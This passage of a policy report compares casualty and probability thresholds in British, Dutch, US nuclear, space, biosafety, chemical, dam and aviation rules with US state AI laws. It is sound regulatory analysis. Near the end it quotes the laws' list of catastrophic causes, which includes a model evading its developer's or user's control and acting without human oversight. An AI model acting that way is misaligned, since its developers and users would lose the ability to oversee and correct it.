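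The technology discussed earlier, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people, would exceed the extended British limit by a factor of 100 and the Dutch limit by a factor of a billion, so it would be "intolerable" under both. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten might provide the hundredfold reduction needed to meet the British limit, but no engineer could show the billionfold reduction needed to meet the Dutch one.

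Neither limit was designed for disasters on this scale. HSE based its number on the risk to people living around one group of plants, and applying it to a million deaths instead of 50 stretches it 20,000-fold. The Dutch limit applies to fixed sites, where distance protects most of the population because a toxic cloud thins as it spreads. But a virus or a piece of software can cause as much harm in a distant city as where it first escaped.

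Experience is also a poor basis for estimating frequencies this low. Pandemics alone have killed far more than a million people at least twice in about 110 years, with influenza in 1918 and with Covid-19, which is roughly two million times as often as the extended British limit would allow. A regulator could reasonably demand that a new technology add very little to this background risk, but no record could confirm that a system met even the British limit.

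The earlier point about mistakes in the analysis applies even more strongly to the Dutch limit for a million deaths. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the analysts had missed a route to disaster, and the true risk in that case were one in 1,000 a year, that possibility alone would put the risk at a million times the limit. A company that claimed to meet the limit would therefore be claiming near-perfect confidence in its analysts.

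### How the same works can pass or fail

Even at ordinary death tolls, whether an activity passes depends on how its boundaries are drawn. HSE's limit covers a "single major industrial activity", which can mean all the units that one company controls within a site boundary, a cross-country pipeline or a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods. If the owner of the invented works built an identical plant next door, the frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths would double to 0.00022, just above the limit. If the owner then sold one plant to another company, each could pass again, even though the danger to the neighbours would be the same.

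The same problem would arise with AI. Suppose a regulator allowed each model a one-in-100-million chance a year of killing a million people. A hundred models at that limit, with independent risks, would together have about a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing such a disaster. The regulator would have to say whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry, and whether a slightly retrained copy counts as a new model.

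The right-hand end of an F-N curve is also the least certain, because the largest accidents are the rarest. If the toxic cloud in the example were 20 times more likely than the analysts thought, the works would fail the British test, and nobody could discover the error by watching the plant for a few decades. HSE warns that a small sample of past accidents can mislead, and that a large one may include accidents that developed differently. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* points out that some published curves mix calculations with historical data. The curve for US nuclear plants is calculated, while those for other man-made disasters come from actual events.

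An F-N limit can also reject the safer of two sites. Take the British limit extended at a slope of −1. One works has a single possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a yearly frequency of 0.00012. The limit at 100 deaths is 0.0001, so it fails. Its neighbour has three possible accidents:

| Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of at least that many deaths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
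| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.000888 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.00008 | 0.000088 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000008 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 |

The neighbour's curve stays below the limit everywhere, so the neighbour passes. But its expected toll is 0.024 deaths a year, twice the 0.012 of the works that failed, and it could have a far larger accident. The test depends only on whether a curve crosses the line, so the amount of risk below the line doesn't affect the result.

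### Expected casualties in US space launches

A limit on expected casualties avoids this inconsistency because it adds up the whole risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, sets such a limit, counting both deaths and serious injuries as casualties. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the current text of the rule, limits the expected number of casualties among the public to one in 10,000 per launch. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. Workers at neighbouring launch sites may face somewhat more risk.

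The main limit gives large accidents no extra weight beyond the number of people they harm. A one-in-10,000 chance of injuring one person reaches the limit, and so does a one-in-10-billion chance of killing a million people. For an accident that kills a million, the limit allows a lower probability per launch than the extended British limit allows per year, but a company that launches often would use this allowance many times a year.

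The FAA once applied the limit to each hazard separately. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from falling debris and set separate allowances for other hazards, so a rocket could use each allowance in full. In 2016 the FAA required operators to combine the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast into one total, and gave launch and re-entry separate allowances.

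The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety also recommended one in 10,000. It wanted the yearly risk to people on the ground to be a third of the risk from ordinary aviation, and low enough that statistics would predict no public casualties for many years. Whether the limit achieves the second aim depends on how many rockets fly. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected toll would be one casualty a year.

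Another part of the rule depends on severity alone. An operator has to consider what would happen if the vehicle failed in any reasonably foreseeable way, however unlikely the failure is. If a failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator doesn't control, the operator normally needs a system that can end the flight, such as one that destroys the rocket. Above 0.01, that system has to meet stricter requirements. An operator can also satisfy this part by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough.

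Suppose a rocket has a one-in-50 chance of failing over a town, and such a failure would cause 0.004 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties from this risk is 0.00008, which is within the main limit, but the operator still needs a flight-ending system because 0.004 is above 0.001. The safeguards a launch needs therefore depend on how severe a failure would be, while permission to launch depends on both severity and probability. An AI regulator could use the same two tests if someone could estimate the harm from a failure.

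The FAA has begun to revise these rules to make licensing easier. The government wants capacity for 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. In November 2026 the FAA proposed letting operators switch off the flight-ending system during some phases of a mission. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026) describes another proposal that would let operators account for a spacecraft breaking up as it falls, which could help them rule out an accident with many casualties. The proposals would change when the safeguards apply, but no change to the one-in-10,000 limit appears in the published summaries.

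### Why nuclear engineers stopped calculating deaths

The NRC's advisers also started with something close to a casualty threshold. In 1976 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed that a serious accident, meaning one with consequences similar to the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million years at each reactor. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the committee called for numerical safety goals. The trial version it published in 1980 gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths by raising the number of those deaths to the power of 1.2.

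The NRC's final policy of 1986 left out the extra weight and set two objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

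Later industry guidance puts these limits at five in ten million and two in a million a year, which implies that an average American has about a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a one-in-500 chance of dying of cancer. The NRC chose 0.1 per cent because it thought this was low enough that people nearby would have "no special concern due to the plant's proximity".

Neither objective limits the number of people an accident may kill. A reactor with 100,000 neighbours could meet both objectives as easily as an identical one with 100, although the same accident could kill a thousand times as many people there. The NRC relied on other measures to address that difference, including siting reactors in less populated areas and planning for evacuation.

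The NRC's 1983 trial policy also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because the NRC saw "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". This gap matters if the method is copied for AI. Schmidt and Gates both worry about terrorists and hostile states, and what they will attempt can't be predicted from equipment failure rates.

Checking the 1986 objectives takes three stages of calculation. Engineers first estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core, then how often radioactive material would escape from the containment building. Finally, they estimate how many people would die, which depends on the weather, where people live and how fast they leave. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* notes that the first two stages are easier to complete than the full calculation.

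The first stage works by multiplying the chances of smaller failures. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and its crew fails to restore power in time one time in ten. The chance of core damage by this route is

1/20 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 20,000 per year

Engineers add up many such routes. They can check the answer without waiting 20,000 years because power cuts and generator failures happen often enough to count. The method works less well when one cause, such as an earthquake, disables several safeguards at once.

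The NRC first tried to limit large releases of radioactive material instead of deaths, proposing that each reactor should have less than one such release in a million years. Its staff then spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission agreed to abandon the work.

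Two other measures took its place in the guidance that the NRC drafted in 1997 for changes to existing plants:

| Measure | Guideline per reactor | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | Risk of fatal cancer |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 a year | Risk of prompt death |

A large early release is one that happens before people nearby can evacuate effectively and could make them ill at once. NRC staff worked backwards from existing plant studies to find a frequency that would keep the risk of prompt death within the 1986 objective. A frequency of one in 100,000 meets the objective of five in ten million if an average person within a mile has at most a one-in-20 chance of dying in such a release, since multiplying the two probabilities gives five in ten million.

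In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, argued for a core damage limit of one in 10,000 because that would mean an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only once every several decades across all the reactors it expected. A limit on core damage can therefore be checked, at least roughly, against experience. It also covers accidents that kill nobody but reveal a weakness in the design.

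These substitutes work because engineers understand reasonably well how a damaged core could lead to deaths. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, with limits on risk helping to set the capability thresholds that companies use day to day. But AI regulators lack the knowledge to work backwards from a death toll to a limit on a model's ability. They would need to know how often a model with that ability leads to an attack and how many people such attacks kill.

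The NRC never treated the numbers as strict limits. In 1990 it decided the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and in 2000 it told its staff to make clear that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. It also left contaminated land out of the objectives. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its advisory committee supported considering a wider change, but the Commission chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

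In March 2026 the NRC presented Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new US reactors that gives companies more say over how risk is measured. American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the agency had changed a proposal on health objectives, and that some commenters had called earlier drafts too rigid. According to Mondaq, applicants now propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that some fixed numbers remain, including a limit of 25 rem on the radiation dose at the edge of the site over two hours, for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand. An inspector can compare a calculated dose with that limit without estimating how many people would die.

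## Hazard classes and quantity limits in biology, chemicals, dams and aviation

Regulators often sort hazards into classes so that they don't have to estimate deaths case by case. They define each class by something an inspector can look up or measure, such as the species of a microbe or the weight of gas in a tank, and attach duties to it. Experts still have to judge how much harm each class could do, but they do this once, when they write the rule, rather than for every laboratory or factory.

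### Risk groups and biosafety levels

US biologists sort microbes into four risk groups. The definitions below follow Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, and the examples for the two highest groups come from WCG, a clinical research company.

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Treatment or vaccine | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not needed | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
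| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Seasonal influenza |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | Anthrax, HIV |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | Ebola, Lassa |

None of these definitions contains a death count. *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives a longer list of criteria. They include how sick people get, how small a dose infects them, how fast the disease spreads, whether people are already immune, how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals, and the case fatality rate, which is the share of patients who die. The death toll depends on the number of patients as well as this rate. A disease that kills 60 per cent of a hundred patients causes 60 deaths, while one that kills half a per cent of a billion patients causes five million.

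Seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year, far more than Ebola has killed in all its recorded outbreaks, yet influenza is two risk groups lower. This ranking makes sense for a laboratory rule because influenza is already widespread, so a leak would add little to its death toll. A technician who catches Ebola may die within two weeks and infect the people who nurse them.

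Risk groups apply to microbes and biosafety levels to laboratories. At level 1, people work on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets. At level 3, air flows inwards and all work with the microbe takes place in cabinets or similar enclosures. Level 4 requires sealed suits or cabinets, and workers shower before they leave. Schmidt suggested these levels as a precedent for AI.

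The biosafety level often matches the risk group, but NIH doesn't treat the two as equivalent. A procedure that sprays a microbe into the air may need a higher level than one that keeps it in a dish, and a weakened strain may need a lower one. Reviewers therefore start from the risk group and adjust the level for what the scientist plans to do.

Under the draft policy, the riskier the work, the more people have to approve it:

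| Research | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Unmodified microbes in group 1 | Nobody, because the policy doesn't cover them |
| Unmodified microbes in group 2 | One or more members of the institution's biosafety committee |
| Microbes in groups 3 and 4 | The full committee |
| New microbes that nobody has classified | The full committee and NIH |

Reporting duties also increase with laboratory level. Under the draft, institutions would have 24 hours to tell NIH about any incident in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory, including an equipment failure that the backup system handled correctly. At level 2, they would report an exposure only if the person needed treatment specific to the microbe involved. The current rules require immediate notice of every overt exposure at level 2, according to the draft's table of changes (NIH, 2026), so the draft would focus reporting more on the higher levels.

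Under the draft, a microbe missing from the list does not automatically fall into group 1, and a laboratory that wants to study a new, unclassified microbe has to wait for permission. Lists usually leave whatever they omit unrestricted.

Genetic engineering makes the classes harder to apply. If an organism contains genes from several microbes, reviewers must consider the highest risk group among the sources and start by assuming that every gene will work as it did in its original host. This may not be cautious enough, because the combination can be more dangerous than any of its parts. NIH has asked the public whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for modified microbes. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still listed the draft as under consideration in mid-November.

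### Select agents and dangerous pathogen research

Biosafety levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents. To prevent theft and misuse, the United States keeps a separate list of select agents, the microbes and toxins that it considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. A 2002 law told officials to consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is and whether treatments and vaccines exist, but didn't require them to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

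The list sets minimum quantities for toxins but not for live microbes. A researcher can hold up to a gram of ricin without registering, but one viable sample of Ebola virus triggers the rules. The underlying reason is that ricin cannot replicate, whereas a laboratory can grow a few virus particles into as many as it wants. NIH likewise compares many proteins to chemical hazards because they cannot replicate.

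Neither system deals fully with experiments that make a microbe more dangerous than its listed form. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) addressed these experiments with two categories. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that an experiment fell into the first category if it used a listed agent and scientists could reasonably expect it to produce a listed outcome, such as faster spread. The second category covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed special government oversight. The Center for Health Security (2025) considered the policy a strong step towards preventing serious accidents and misuse.

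The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" while they wrote a replacement policy. Its other instructions included ending such funding in "countries of concern" such as China, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order's list of worrying experiments resembled the earlier one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but it was unclear whether the old categories would survive.

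They did not. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy and moved from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It applies to any biological agent and bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions:

- The experiment aims to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce it or has a substantial risk of doing so. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one.
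- The result could have "significant negative societal consequences".

An independent body must review any experiment that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it. The ban covers purely computational work only if it involves a country, institution or person of concern. However, the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. The select agent rules remain in force.

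The second condition is close to a casualty threshold but has no number. It covers consequences that the policy defines as substantial harm to a critical system, and the public health example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Like a threshold based on recovery, this test depends on the size of the community, so an outbreak might qualify with far fewer deaths in a small country than in a large one.

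The policy also deals with the vagueness of "can" in "can kill a million people". Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are possible but very unlikely. Reviewers must still judge which likelihoods are non-trivial, but the definition gives them a minimum probability, expressed in words.

A definition is harder to apply than the list it replaces, which a scientist could check in a minute. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an experiment could overwhelm hospitals. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the policy defines its categories too broadly, and that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and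 treat disease. Researchers who guess wrong can lose federal funding for up to five years, so they have a strong reason to avoid borderline work.

Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept potentially dangerous projects on hold until NIH set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's list, with entries up to 16 November, included no notice setting those requirements.

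### Chemical sites and tonnage

The European Union regulates chemical sites by how much of a hazardous substance they hold. The current rules, the Seveso III directive of 2012, are named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. For most of the substances it names, the directive sets one tonnage at which a site enters the lower tier and a larger one at which it enters the upper tier. For chlorine, these are 10 and 25 tonnes.

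Operators of lower-tier sites must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also write a detailed safety report, prepare an emergency plan and give the local authority the information it needs to plan for the area around the site. Officials inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they set a schedule based on each site's hazards. Britain's version of these rules covers the British major hazard sites described earlier.

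An operator can't escape by holding several chemicals in amounts just below their limits. Inspectors divide the quantity of each substance by its limit and add the results for substances with the same type of hazard. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, which has a lower-tier limit of 50, scores

6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1

A total of 1 or more puts the site in the lower tier. This closes the same kind of loophole as adding up accident frequencies does on an F-N curve.

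The limits vary widely by substance. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, reaches the upper tier at 150 kilograms, while petrol reaches it at 25,000 tonnes. Officials based these figures on how toxic, flammable or explosive each substance is. European lawmakers amended the original directive in 1987 and 1988 after disasters at Bhopal and Basel. The precise numbers are partly conventional, since chlorine, for example, does not suddenly become more dangerous at its limit of 25 tonnes.

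The tonnage limits also don't depend on who is nearby. A site with 24 tonnes of chlorine beside a school is in the lower tier, while one with 26 tonnes in an empty valley is in the upper tier. The directive deals with location separately, through planning rules that keep homes and hazardous sites apart. Some US rules set limits that depend on who is nearby. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

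The US Risk Management Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency runs, combines a quantity limit with an estimate of who could be harmed. It covers any process with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine, or about 1.1 tonnes, roughly a ninth of the European lower limit. The company must then describe a worst-case scenario, and the rule fixes most of the assumptions:

1. The vessel or pipe that would release the most loses its entire contents. For a toxic gas, this takes ten minutes.
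2. The wind is light and the air is still enough to keep the cloud together.
3. Walls and other passive barriers may reduce the release, but alarms and automatic valves don't count because they might fail.
4. The company calculates how far the gas would travel before most people could breathe it for an hour without lasting harm.
5. It draws a circle with that radius and counts the residents inside.

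A company with a 10-tonne tank must therefore model a release of one tonne a minute. The final count is much larger than the likely death toll, because the wind would carry the cloud in one direction and many people in its path would survive. But two companies with the same tank and surroundings should get similar answers, and neither has to estimate how likely the accident is.

The worst-case result helps determine the company's duties. If the cloud would reach no homes or public places, and the process has had no accident in the past five years that harmed people or the environment off site, the company has few other duties. Other processes need a prevention programme. Those in the strictest class, which includes much of the chemical industry, also need a systematic analysis of what could go wrong and a review of every significant change to the equipment. In 1999, Congress restricted public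 access to the worst-case results because it feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. A public register of the most dangerous AI capabilities could create the same problem.

### Dams and the people below them

US dam regulators come closest to counting deaths, but they stop at one. Guidelines from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) define three classes by what would happen if a dam failed or somebody operated it wrongly:

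| Class | Probable deaths | Other losses | Flood the dam should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | None | Small, mostly to the owner | 1 in 100 a year |
| Significant hazard | None | Serious economic or environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| High hazard | One or more | Not needed for this class | The largest flood reasonably possible at the site |

The last column comes from FEMA's guidance on design floods, which also lets engineers justify a different figure with a detailed study. Owners of high-hazard dams usually need an emergency plan and face more frequent inspections, although the details vary by state.

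To classify a dam, an engineer models the flood that would follow a breach and looks for occupied buildings in its path. People who are only passing through the valley generally don't count. The class doesn't depend on the dam's condition, so a new dam in good repair is "high hazard" if a family lives below it. If a developer later builds houses on the flood plain, a low-hazard dam may become a high-hazard one, and its owner may have to pay for a larger spillway.

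Starting the top class at one death makes dams easier to classify. Engineers can usually tell whether a flood would reach a house, but the number of deaths depends on the time of day, the warning and how quickly people leave. But this puts a dam above one farmhouse in the same class as a dam above a city. The national inventory lists more than 90,000 dams, and roughly one in six is high hazard, so officials need another way to decide which high-hazard dams to inspect and repair first.

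The Canadian Dam Association divides the same range more finely. Its guidelines class a dam as "high" if a failure would kill up to 10 people, "very high" for up to 100 and "extreme" above that. These are true casualty thresholds, and the highest is one ten-thousandth of the figure in the Schmidt formula. They also require better estimates, because overestimating or underestimating deaths by a factor of three will often put a Canadian dam in the wrong class but would rarely change the class of an American one.

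### Aircraft failures and one in a billion

Aircraft regulators classify failures rather than aircraft. For each system on a large airliner, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing, and the worst effect determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
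| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Koessler and colleagues trace the last figure to guidance that the FAA issued in 1988 on failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". Regulators derived it from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. If an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each one's share is

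1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The first two numbers came from experience, but the 100 was an assumption that made the arithmetic convenient. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test for such a low failure rate directly. Engineers instead multiply the failure rates of smaller parts, as they do for nuclear reactors.

The limit is easier to understand when applied to a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they will fly 90 million hours in total. A catastrophic failure with a probability right at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time. The limits are looser for small aircraft, rising to one in a million per flight hour for the simplest single-engine piston planes, which carry fewer people and would become too expensive if they had to meet the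 airliner standard.

Above a certain number of deaths, aviation regulators don't set stricter limits on how likely a failure can be. The limit is the same for a failure that would destroy an airliner with 50 people aboard as for one that would destroy an airliner with 500. Regulators also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. An engineer who calculates that a bolt will break once in ten billion hours must still provide a second way to hold the part in place.

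Software needed a different approach because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes problems whenever certain conditions occur. Aviation authorities therefore use the severity class to decide how carefully a company must develop and check its software. Under DO-178C, the industry's standard, software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, while software that cannot affect safety must meet none. This is probably the most useful part of aviation safety for an AI regulator to copy, since it links duties to severity without requiring an estimate of probability.

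This approach still depends on putting each failure in the right class. Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control program on the 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The program relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

### Low entry points and several tiers

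All these systems begin far below a million deaths:

| System | What officials look at | Where the duties begin | Where the strictest class begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | Disease, spread, treatment and type of work | Disease that is rarely serious | Lethal disease that usually has no treatment |
| Seveso III (chlorine) | Quantity on site | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| US dams | Homes and property in the flood's path | Damage to property | One probable death |
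| Airliners | Effect of a failure | Extra work for the crew | Multiple deaths |

Starting the rules at a low level of hazard adds little burden because the first duties are light, such as registering a site or having a colleague review an experiment. It also reduces the harm from a badly placed cut-off. A site with slightly too little chlorine for the upper tier still has a prevention policy and regular inspections. With a single threshold at a million deaths, a system that officials wrongly judged able to kill only 900,000 people would face no special rules.

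Koessler and colleagues describe how several risk thresholds could work together for AI. Risk above the highest threshold would be unacceptable under any circumstances. A company could proceed with a risk between the thresholds if it took specified measures, such as collecting more information or notifying a regulator, and could proceed without further safeguards if the risk was below the lowest. They would use training compute as a first filter and capability tests to trigger the more demanding measures. This resembles the US chemical rules, where the quantity of chemicals at a site determines whether the programme covers the site, and a closer assessment determines what the site must do.

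### Where AI differs

An AI model has no equivalent of a tonnage, because anyone who has the file can copy it. In the Noema interview, Schmidt said that published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, "immediately go throughout the world", including to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Deleting half the copies of a published model barely reduces the danger, whereas removing half the chlorine from a site makes that site safer. A model is more like a live microbe, for which the select agent rules set no minimum quantity. The comparison is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can control access to it and a thief would need many specialised chips to run a frontier model at scale.

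Officials can classify chlorine before anyone fills a tank because chemists know what it does. People discover some of an AI model's abilities only after training, and Schmidt said in the same interview that they have to question a new model "chunk by chunk by chunk". He concluded that other AI systems would have to do much of the checking. Pathogen research offers a partial precedent because its experiments can also produce unexpected results. Under the July 2026 policy, a scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI could move a model into a higher class whenever testers found a new ability, but it would come too late for a model whose weights were already public.

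The lack of an accident record is harder to work around. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "little data from past incidents" with AI, so estimates had to rely on models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. Aircraft regulators, by contrast, could start from one serious accident per million flight hours. Their record was so good that maritime regulators used it to work out how much risk to accept at sea.

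Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm from AI. Aviation and biosafety authorities get much of their information from failures that killed nobody and exposures that made nobody ill. A regulator can require reports of such incidents only from companies its rules cover, so a threshold of a million deaths would exempt many of the systems whose smaller failures could help regulators set the cut-offs.

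## Casualty numbers written into AI laws

Three US states have passed laws that define a catastrophic AI risk by a number of casualties, and all three now set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident. The figure in the Schmidt formula is about 20,000 times larger. A disaster that hurts no one can also qualify if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

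California was first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Earlier bills in California and New York had used different figures:

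| Bill or law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models |
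| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |

ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* sets out SB 1047's definition. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether, say, 20 deaths were enough.

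### The definition word by word

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, a catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to casualties or damage above the two figures. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

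- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list.

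"Foreseeable and material" is the only part of the definition that deals with probability, and it specifies no number or time period. Lawyers usually call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated it, and a risk material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. These words exclude a translation program that might garble a message between nuclear commanders, but they leave unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people is material. Britain's HSE uses almost the same death toll in its limit for industrial sites, and pairs it with a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. The state laws use the figure of 50 deaths without a frequency, so two companies could estimate the same probability and disagree about whether the law requires them to do anything.

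"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the main cause. A model that explains one step of a forty-step recipe could still qualify if the attacker would otherwise have failed at that step. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act used a more exact test, counting harm inflicted by a person against the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". That is close to a test of uplift, which the current wording doesn't clearly require.

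Deaths and serious injuries count equally, and neither New York nor Illinois defines a serious injury. Damage to tangible or intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage imply a value of about $20 million per casualty, well above the $8 million or so that the Environmental Protection Agency was using for a death. New York's original threshold of 100 people implied $10 million. Lawmakers may never have done this calculation, but they gave people more weight relative to property when they lowered the casualty threshold and left the dollar threshold unchanged.

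The list of causes may exclude more disasters than the casualty threshold does. Suppose hackers working for a hostile state direct a model step by step as it shuts down a power grid, and 300 hospital patients die. The model didn't help with any of the listed weapons, people supervised it throughout, and it obeyed its user. On a plain reading, this isn't a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws, though both Schmidt and Gates worry about this kind of attack. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

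The definition also excludes most accidents. If a model running a chemical plant misreads a gauge and causes an explosion that kills 200 people, the second cause probably doesn't apply, because a human operator who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. A Seveso inspector, by contrast, doesn't need to establish whether a chlorine release was intentional.

The laws make three exclusions. The first, for information that is already public, matters most and comes up in the last test case below. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a weapon that American forces use lawfully never counts. The last covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This seems only to repeat the main definition, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

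### Three test cases

If a man used a frontier model to make a nerve agent and released it in a railway station, killing 40 people, the cause would be on the list, but the deaths alone would be too few to meet the threshold. Eleven serious injuries would bring the total to 51, which is enough, and a gas that kills 40 people in a station would probably injure many more than 11. If nobody else were injured, the attack would meet the threshold only if it also did more than $1 billion of damage.

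The definition is about risks, though, and a company has to assess those in advance. A model that can help someone kill 40 people at a quiet time can help him kill 80 at rush hour, so the developer should have treated the danger as catastrophic before the attack. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the attack afterwards. The laws require a report of harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a lawyer could argue that no such risk had materialised if the attack hurt only 40 people.

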